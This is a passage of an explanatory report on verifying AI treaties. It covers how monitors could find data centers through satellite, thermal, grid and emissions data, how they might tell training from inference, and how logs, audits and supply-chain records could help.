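A data center's cooling equipment has to match its power use, since the electricity ends up as heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Counting the fans takes very sharp images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The power that the computers use, called IT power, then follows:

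IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimate the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

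The power per chip depends on the chip model, which satellite images cannot show. The researchers infer it from which company owns the chips and what that company was buying about three months before the building opened. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents.

### Google's data center in Omaha

For example, in a close-up of one building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit for the site lists the towers' water capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals 212 megawatts under a standard industry conversion. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

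The next step, estimating IT power from cooling capacity, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each of the site's three working buildings at only 79 megawatts. Applying the general formula to 210.5 megawatts would give at least 175 megawatts, so the researchers evidently gave other evidence more weight. Cooling equipment limits how much a building can run, but the owner may stay well below that limit.

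The chip estimate depends even more on assumptions. The first and third buildings have the same estimated power, but the first has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third about 111,000, because the third opened two years later and Google's newer chips do more work per watt. This difference would not be visible in a photograph of the roof and cooling towers. The whole site has an estimated 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in roughly two weeks.

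Omaha also suggests how much warning a monitor would get. Land clearing began in November 2021, almost two and a half years before the first building was running in April 2024. But cleared land doesn't show what will be built on it, and the equipment that identifies a data center is installed late. At the second building, an image from July 2024 shows three cooling towers in place, less than four months before the estimated start of operations. At the third, the first towers had fans about eight months before the estimated start. A monitor who waited for the cooling equipment would have several months' notice instead of more than two years.

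Larger sites don't necessarily take longer. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that it takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. The shortest time is the projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis.

### How accurate and complete is the catalog?

Manufacturers' data suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. The errors found so far have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The model may do worse on a new site,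 because the researchers adjusted it to fit some of these comparisons.

A power estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 10-megawatt one, but it can't catch an owner who declares 100 megawatts and installs 130. Additional sources help detect such discrepancies. The researchers had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

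Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center is harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

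As of December 3, 2026, the catalog covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025, it covered 13 American sites and about 15% of capacity. These percentages don't measure the chance that the researchers would find a given site, because the uncataloged capacity is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, covers mostly the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of capacity.

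The method can work on small sites once somebody knows where they are. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* describes a data center in North Carolina with 36 megawatts of IT power and 43,000 H100-equivalents, drawing partly on the company's own disclosures. But the companies in the catalog were not trying to hide their buildings, so these sites, like North Korea's announced tests, show how well monitoring works without concealment.

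### Checking announcements against photographs

Companies sometimes give a misleading picture of their progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares announcements by Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. In October 2024 Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman and said it had broken ground, which a free satellite image from the day before confirms. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that workers had not yet finished the foundations. In August part of the foundation was still bare. Khazna first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the initial phase.

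Data centers are difficult to identify early. For example, an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that points to a data center.

The second case is Colossus in Memphis, where the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation was about the same size as the larger one, so the study puts its capacity at another 150 megawatts, which matches what the utility said it would supply. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The study is not a fully independent test of the method, because its author had also worked on Epoch AI's image analysis.

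Counting equipment at Colossus also exposed an apparent permit violation. The owner had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the owner began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts would struggle to work out a site's power use or the number and type of its chips from images. The results so far suggest that they were too pessimistic about power but largely right about chips. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images taken while a building has no roof offer a partial way around this problem, because they can show how its owner plans to arrange the racks of servers.

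### Searching without a tip

All of these analysts knew roughly where to look. A treaty monitor would also have to find sites that nobody had mentioned, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to this. The buildings can be too generic to recognize, and smaller data centers may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building. Clouds can also block the view.

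Cost is another obstacle, at least for private researchers. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million, and the images might not be sharp enough to count fans. A government with its own satellites could do this more cheaply, but would still need someone to examine the images.

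Software could do some of that work. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models recognize infrastructure in free images with pixels ten meters wide. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% for data centers. This score combines the share of its data center labels that were correct with the share of real data centers it recognized. Substations were much harder, with scores below 40% for the two main types.

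These results come from an easier task than a real search. Each image was 600 meters across and centered on a known facility, so the model only had to choose among types of infrastructure. A country the size of China would fill about 27 million such images, nearly all without a data center. A model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give analysts about 27,000 false alarms to check. They could shorten the list by starting near large power lines, or by buying sharper images of only the flagged places.

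### What heat shows

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, which indicates how warm a surface is. They can show whether the equipment on a data center's roof is running, which an ordinary photograph usually cannot.

The main limit of thermal satellite imagery is its low resolution. According to NASA (2026), thermal infrared needs larger detector elements than visible light, as well as cooling systems that add weight and cost. Public thermal satellites have therefore had pixels 60 to 100 meters across, and the next generation's will be about 50 to 60 meters, so one pixel can cover a whole building.

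An investigation in Uruguay shows how weak the heat signal is at the resolution of the Landsat satellites. The news outlet Amenaza Roboto, in work published by the Pulitzer Center, studied a state-owned data center in the city of Pando with a maximum capacity of 12 megawatts. The journalists compared more than 32,000 Landsat temperature readings from the years before construction and the years after the servers started, using two nearby warehouses as controls.

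The site became 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings, of which 0.2°C was a background trend. Replacing plants with a building and pavement explained 83% of the rest. Only 0.32°C came from running the servers and their cooling. The satellite passes at 10:30 in the morning and the data center was never full, so the signal could be stronger at other times or at a busier site. Still, detecting the signal took years of data and a known opening date. For a data center of about ten megawatts, this method can confirm that it is operating but would be a poor way to locate it.

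A better-known study, reported by Fortune (2026), overstates the heat signal. It found that land around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by about 2°C on average. Critics objected that the study had not separated the servers' heat from the effect of paving over vegetation, and that its pixels were a kilometer wide. The Uruguayan result supports the critics, since an empty warehouse would have caused most of the warming there.

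Commercial thermal images are much sharper. The British company SatVu offers pixels of 3.5 meters, small enough to separate a row of cooling units from the roof around it. In December 2025 it released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) says that active cooling units and transformers stand out from dormant ones in the image. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, reports that the site is probably a mine that uses 700 megawatts, and that SatVu probably took the image in 2023, before its first satellite failed.

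A replacement, HotSat-2, has been in orbit since March 30, 2026, and WMO's *Satellite* database lists it as operational. SatVu reports in *First light, real insight* (2026) that it photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. The company also says it can often detect a data center's startup days or weeks before the owner announces it. It sells this service to investors and has published no error rates for it.

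Drones can do the same at close range. At a data center in Vineland, the monitoring company SynMax found that the cooling equipment on a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025 was uniformly cold, and concluded that the unit was not yet running. Such evidence would help a treaty monitor catch false statements about whether a site is in use.

Heat is much weaker evidence of what a site is for. The Rockdale image shows a Bitcoin mine, but a thermal camera would pick up warm chillers and transformers at an AI data center too. Coverage is also limited. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so a single pass over a country the size of China would take about 600,000 scenes. An owner can also build in coastal waters, where *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026)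 expects thermal imaging to be of negligible use.

### Following the power lines

A large data center needs a strong connection to the grid, and a company cannot easily hide a high-voltage line. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) used this to sort areas with known data centers by size. It first labeled the clear cases from their estimated power use, counting 20 megawatts or more as large. It then trained software to sort the uncertain areas using their distance from power lines, substations and power plants, along with regional generating capacity. It labeled 40 areas as large and 151 as small, and three remained uncertain. A monitor can therefore use power infrastructure to choose which districts to examine closely. It is less useful for identifying a specific building, since the same lines may also serve a factory next door.

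Utility records are more precise because they show how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use more power during the day than at night, while a data center's use stays fairly level around the clock. A utility can easily see a steady load of ten megawatts, but smelters and paper mills have such loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten also list chip factories, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses.

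Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest facilities to tell apart from AI data centers. American officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A utility can rule out a hospital or a smelter from the customer's name and the building. But a mine is also a building full of computers, with its own cooling and substation, so it would make a good cover story for an AI data center. Fluctuations in power use during training might distinguish the two, though detecting them requires much more detailed measurements than a monthly bill provides.

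Data centers are also numerous. The same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above ten megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most were not built for AI.

Utility records also require the utility's cooperation, which a government breaking a treaty would not allow. They don't cover a data center that generates its own electricity, which is no longer unusual because developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection increasingly install gas turbines.

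### When the data center has its own power plant

Gas turbines remove one trace of a data center but add others, because they are visible from above and emit nitrogen oxides, which some satellites can measure. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the mainland United States every hour, to look for this pollution from the power plant that supplies Colossus 2.

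TEMPO's pixels, about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, are too large to show the plant as a separate object. The researchers rotated each observation so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged two weeks of observations at a time, and subtracted the pollution that had been there before the turbines arrived. A plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms per hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms per hour, about 19 times the rate expected from the permit for the planned permanent turbines.

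The permitted amount of nitrogen oxides is about 47 kilograms per hour, and Gauld and colleagues would not have detected emissions at that level. Most of the turbines lacked the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and an evader could escape this method by installing it.

Smaller plants would escape detection even without the equipment. Turbines that lacked it emitted about 0.93 grams per hour for each kilowatt of capacity. At that rate, a 100-megawatt plant would emit 93 kilograms per hour, less than a fifth of the rate for the first plume that TEMPO detected, and a ten-megawatt plant would emit only about nine. The method works for a dirty plant near one gigawatt, but it detects only the power plant, and the monitor has to identify the plant's customer in some other way.

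### Where the ten-megawatt figure comes from

The limit of about ten megawatts for reliable satellite searches comes from a single classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample above ten megawatts and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

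Those four were the only sites in the sample below ten megawatts, and none was between 3.2 and ten, so the results fit a detection limit of four megawatts as well as one of ten. Four misses are also too few to show that the method can't detect small sites. A method that recognized half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

The perfect score for sites above ten megawatts has a similar weakness. Even a classifier that misses nothing must be tested on at least 29 sites to support a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites Clymer tested, and they give no false alarm rate. They describe the result as evidence that detection is possible at this scale, not as a lower limit on the size of site that satellites can find. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort or with better cameras than the public has.

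Nobody has published a figure for data centers comparable to the explosive yield that the test-ban network detects 90% of the time. Ten megawatts is a reasonable working estimate of the smallest detectable data center, but it isn't tied to a known probability of detection.

Detection should become harder at about this size because large cooling towers only make economic sense above five to ten megawatts. Below that, a data center can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel. A ten-megawatt data center fits into about 2,000 square meters. A group of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual, because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

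### Detectability by size

Koopmanschap and Barten use this reasoning to compare facilities of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Facility | Power | What is visible outside | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but detection is not certain |
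| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for the building's size | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | A hidden site cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive appearance or power use | No distinctive appearance or power use |

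The second row matters most for the proposed treaties because a site of that size could reach the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in about a month. Reaching the stricter limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in the same time takes only 1,000 chips, and satellites are already poor at detecting sites that small. Newer chips make detection harder because they do more computing per kilowatt, and the North Carolina site has more than one H100-equivalent per kilowatt of IT power.

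Aircraft and drones can resolve details of a few centimeters and look at a building from the side, which might help with the one-megawatt sites, but they have to fly over the country with permission or in secret. Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the machines from outside networks.

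Human sources may be better than any of these methods at finding the smallest facilities. An employee can report a 0.1-megawatt facility as easily as a large one, although a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer documents.

Using several methods together improves the odds of finding a hidden data center if the methods fail for different reasons. A building that looks ordinary may still have a suspiciously large electricity bill, and a site with its own generators may have too many exhaust stacks for a warehouse. If two independent methods each missed half of all hidden sites, only a quarter would escape both.

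The last column of the table is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment needs more research, and they did not test it. They offer only a rough upper bound for the largest hidden site, based on the number of chips whose owners are unknown. Epoch AI is more confident about large data centers, arguing in its 2025 introduction to the catalog that massive chillers are hard to hide.

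The method Epoch AI uses elsewhere doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because of how they are cooled, even though Amazon had no need to conceal them. An evader could copy the design, put the building among ordinary warehouses and generate power on site with clean turbines. The building would still need a substation or a gas supply, and its builders would know what it was. Epoch AI also expects such designs to become less practical as data centers pack more power into the same space.

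## Can an outsider tell that a data center is training a model?

Suppose a monitor has found a 140-megawatt data center and has good reason to think it holds 100,000 H100s. Those chips could complete the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in about a month. They could instead spend the month answering customers' questions (inference) or running thousands of small experiments, and the building would look the same from above. Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because the two move rock in different ways. But training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

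Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of a study of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone if developers build it under current conditions. The *Summary* notes that if states ban large training runs and an owner says it is doing only inference, the other states therefore need a way to check. Some owners plan for both uses from the start. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips that can do either.

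Without other evidence, a monitor might start from how common frontier training is. The world's AI chips add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers use less than half of that. They use some of their share for inference. An AI data center picked at random is therefore probably not training a frontier model, but this is weak evidence about a site that a monitor already has reason to suspect.

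### Why the power draw rises and falls

Training has a rhythm that ordinary inference lacks. In each step of a large run, every chip runs the model forward on its own portion of the data to make predictions, then backward to calculate how the model's numbers should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all apply the same correction, and they must wait for this exchange to finish before starting the next step.

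Chips need much more power to compute than to communicate, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. It covers training runs on tens of thousands of chips. Because the chips compute and wait in unison, the whole data center's power draw rises and falls with them. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth these swings, puts the drop for an H100 at 80% within milliseconds. Chips can also pause together while the system saves a copy of the unfinished model.

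Inference spreads its work over smaller groups of servers that don't need to synchronize with each other. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), its power fluctuations may therefore be smaller than those of training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft's servers that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference.

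### How large and how fast the swings are

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the size of the swing from the specifications of the H100. The chip draws up to 700 watts at work and about 100 when idle, and a tenth of the electricity is lost on the way from the grid to the chip:

swing per chip = (700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 = 667 watts

If 100,000 chips go from full power to idle together, the site's demand falls by 66.7 megawatts, almost half of the 140 megawatts in the example. That drop is roughly the amount of power 55,000 households use, and demand would fall and recover this way every few seconds. The real swing may be smaller, because good training software lets chips communicate while they compute, so they are idle less often.

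The power swing shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. A run on 10,000 H100s would produce a swing of at most 6.7 megawatts. A run on 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the strictest proposed ban's limit in a month, would produce one of at most about 0.7 megawatts. A monitor would have to distinguish that swing from everything else on the local grid.

Measured power swings repeat as often as once a second or as slowly as once every few tens of seconds. *Forced Oscillations* reports that power can also fluctuate 5 to 30 times per second during the high-power part of each cycle. Utility bills and hourly meter readings average out all of these changes. Even a meter that takes one reading per second would miss or distort swings shorter than two seconds.

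### What the grid could reveal

Grid operators already collect readings about once a second at many substations. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such readings can show that several data centers are working in step. Its purpose is to help operators plan power reserves, but a treaty monitor with access to the readings could try the same thing.

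They simulated three AI data centers of 200 to 250 megawatts each, connected to a standard model of the New England grid and taking part in the same training work. Their method removes slow trends from the three power readings and then calculates how much of the remaining variation a single shared pattern can explain. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the result is:

index = (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

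The index is 0.33 when the sites vary independently and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. An alarm goes off when the index stays high enough for long enough. The sites never looked fully independent, and the index was typically about 0.52 even in normal periods, because the air conditioning at all three ran in similar cycles.

The test had 770 overlapping periods, and the sites were in step in 102 of them. The method detected 52% of those and raised a false alarm in 20.8% of the others. At those rates, it would raise about 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones, so nearly three out of four alarms would be wrong. Many of the missed episodes lasted only a few seconds. A monitor could watch for weeks, which should help, but the shared air-conditioning cycles would continue throughout.

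All three simulated sites were training, so the test shows how well the method detects sites whose power use rises and falls together, but not how well it distinguishes training from inference, which a treaty monitor would also need to know. The simulated loads may also be unrealistic. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that power spikes when chips communicate, whereas *EasyRider* and Choukse and colleagues describe a drop. A search for shared movement could work in either case, but such a basic disagreement is a reason to want measurements from real sites.

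### Beyond the substation

Under some conditions the swings could be noticeable much farther away. Nvidia writes that sudden changes in a data center's demand can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid. Power plants can't compensate quickly because they take one to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand.

The swings can also set off larger oscillations. Generators on a grid affect each other through the power lines, and groups of them can alternately speed up and slow down relative to groups in other regions. On large grids this happens at about 0.1 to 1 cycles per second. A training step that takes one to ten seconds repeats at the same rate, so each step can add to the oscillation, like a well-timed push to a child on a swing.

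This is a training run's closest equivalent to a seismic wave. In principle, a sensor elsewhere on the same grid could record it without the data center's permission. But the effect depends on the run's power swings happening to match one of the grid's natural frequencies, and other equipment can also make a grid oscillate. At best, the sensor would show that something was pulsing, and a monitor would still have to find out where and why.

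Grid operators want to get rid of this signal. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns that without countermeasures the swings might damage generators and turbines at nearby power plants. Siemens Energy sells equipment to prevent this, so it has an interest in the warning, but *EasyRider* reports that authorities have turned down some new data centers because of the instability that training can cause.

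### What smoothing removes

Engineers can smooth the power draw at several points between the chip and the grid. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, describes capacitors inside the servers that absorb disturbances lasting microseconds to milliseconds. For longer swings, Nvidia's GB200 has settings that limit how fast power can rise or fall and keep it above a minimum. The chip then keeps drawing power while it waits between training steps, which wastes some electricity but keeps the pauses from showing up in the load on the grid.

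*EasyRider* proposes storing energy in each rack of servers, so that when the rack's demand drops by 80%, the power it draws from the grid falls gradually over tens of seconds. A training step usually takes less time than that, so most of the step-by-step rhythm would disappear from the power drawn from the grid.

Larger batteries can do the same for a whole site. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) models a combination of batteries and supercapacitors that keeps demand mostly between 120 and 130 megawatts, with brief exceptions during severe bursts. It focuses on swings of about 0.5 cycles per second, which are the most dangerous for the modeled grid. Such smoothing could leave weaker traces at other frequencies, which a sensitive meter close to the site might still detect.

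Software can be enough on its own. Ardestani and colleagues report that software smoothing completely mitigated the power pulses at the Meta data center. This is one company's experience with one site, but the site is a working cluster of about 150 megawatts, larger than the one in the example.

Honest owners also have good reasons to smooth a data center's power draw. Smoothing helps the local grid, and in some places a company may not get a grid connection without it. A steady power draw is therefore evidence of neither cheating nor inference, whereas a state that digs a huge cavity under a mountain to muffle a nuclear test has to explain the cavity. Strong, regular pulses would still point to training, but a monitor should expect to see them less and less often at the substation.

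A battery that smooths a site's power draw over seconds or minutes can't hide that the site has drawn 140 megawatts for a month. The pulses also remain on the chips' side of the battery, where a sensor inside the building could record them.

### When training consists of inference

The way developers now train models would complicate detection even if power readings were perfect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, for example by writing several programs to solve one problem. Software or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model being trained to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely, and repeats the cycle.

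Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is inference, in which the chips run the model forward to generate text, just as they do for a customer. Only the adjustment afterward involves the backward calculation typical of training. Rollouts also don't require all the chips to exchange results after every step, so they should produce weaker pulses than pretraining.

In its paper on compute-based policies, Epoch AI estimated that the computation spent on training models to reason had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. That growth can't last long, because even a tenfold increase every five months is about 250-fold a year, and developers would soon run out of chips.

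Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without any change in its pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's data on three successive models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A monitor who looked only for the pulses of pretraining could miss much of the work that produces such gains.

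Sometimes nobody can tell whether a computation is part of training while it is running. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system in which AI companies log everything their chips do. The system counts rollouts as internal inference, and its log has a separate field for whether a customer's request later feeds into training. In the paper's example of a company's report, 19% of computing capacity serves customers and another 2% serves customers whose exchanges the company then uses to improve its models. The chips do the same work in both cases, and no sensor on them can measure what the company will later do with the text.

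A treaty can deal with part of this through its definitions. It could count all rollouts toward a run's total FLOP, or also regulate large-scale inference. But the monitor would then need to know what the output was for, and that information is in the company's files.

### What needs access

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods that work inside the data center or rely on its staff. The table compares the main kinds of technical and documentary evidence.

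| Evidence | Where a monitor gets it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | From outside | Approximate capacity, and whether the cooling is on |
| Power readings at the substation | From the utility | Pulses from training, if nothing smooths them |
| Counters and security features in the chips | Inside the servers | What kind of work each chip is doing |
| Network taps | On the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the work that the owner declared |
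| Power sensors and re-run samples | In the server racks and on a separate, trusted computer | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the chips' time |
| Company logs | From the owner | What each job was for, if the logs are honest |

AI chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari used nine such measurements to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. That figure does not show how well a classifier would do if the owner deliberately disguised the work. The readings also come from machines that the owner controls, so a monitor would need some assurance that nobody has altered them.

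Network taps would intercept the data that chips send each other. Large training runs depend on the connections between chips, so MIRI suggests that limiting the speed of those connections could restrict the runs. It also suggests letting inspectors watch a sample of a site's normal work for a while to learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are harmless.

Inspectors can also check the owner's account of what the chips did by repeating part of the work. The owner declares which programs the chips ran and on what data. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Power sensors help them estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs account for much less than that total, the chips also did undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping the owner's data confidential during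 these checks, since few companies or governments would let a rival read their code.

This method requires accurate power sensors. At Meta's data center, readings from the power supplies in the racks were consistently too high, and engineers had to correct them using readings from panels that serve several racks. Inspectors also need to know which chips are in use. A GB200 does about twice as much computing per watt as an H100, so mistaking one for the other would throw off the estimated total by a factor of about two.

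Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that an owner could get around the chip-based methods, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. States could introduce whistleblower programs and staff interviews much sooner, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

A state could also try to avoid having to identify training by restricting some data centers to chips that cannot train models. MIRI favors developing such chips. The inference chips now on the market would probably be inefficient at pretraining, but a determined state might manage to use them anyway. Even a chip that could not train at all might still produce rollouts for reinforcement learning, and the owner would then need fewer ordinary chips to update the model's weights.

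### Relying on the company's records

Logs are the only evidence in the table that directly records the purpose of a job. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, each entry lists the chips' hours, the user, the model and the data, and links to any other jobs it started. Companies would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. The summary would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not make its models more capable.

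Dean and Larsen doubt the basic version could verify a slowdown of AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for their purpose of checking that a company has moved a large share of its chips from research to serving customers.

An error of 6% is less reassuring for a limit on single training runs. If the whole error were one hidden run, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could be using 6,000 of them for it. At 40% utilization, those could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. A larger company could hide a larger run within the same percentage.

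Voluntary access has already shown another limitation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. As one of three remedies, it offers figures on how the company divides its computing capacity. Anthropic also lets in outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what METR was able to publish after an unusually open look at how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

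METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic didn't want its confidential information to help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, and it would be stronger between rival states. Without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as they have to trust the American government when it cites secret seismic data. METR also reports that even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

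### How outside estimates have fared

Outside researchers regularly estimate how much computation went into well-known models, and the accuracy of their estimates gives some idea of how much an outsider can learn about a run that nobody is hiding. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high.

Four days before Anthropic's disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That may be right for the largest models, but most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26, so his figure would be more than ten times too high for a typical Claude model.

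A more careful estimate shows where such errors come from. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov revised his earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The usual formula for the computation in pretraining is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the numbers in the model that it uses to process each token, or fragment of text. Running the model forward takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and the backward calculation takes about four more.

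Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter as much. The number of parameters affects the result both directly and through the number of tokens, which is calculated from it.

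His estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000, because he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of the 8-bit arithmetic he had assumed. Running a quarter of the operations at half the speed takes half as many chips over the same period.

None of these inputs would be visible in a satellite image or an electricity bill. Nesov worked partly from the profit margins on selling access to the models, and a secret model that nobody sells has no such margins. He corrected his estimate because Anthropic had published a figure, not because he had found a better way to observe the run.

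A monitor who knows a site's capacity can at least calculate the largest run the site could have completed in a given time, and so rule out sites too small to have broken a limit. If a site is large enough, the actual run could be anywhere from zero to that maximum, and the monitor would need to get inside, or find someone who has been there, to narrow the range.

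## Do chip production and sales records show where the chips are?

A building with 1,000 H100s can look like a hotel from above, but its chips came from the same few factories as everyone else's. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the few companies that this supply chain depends on. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

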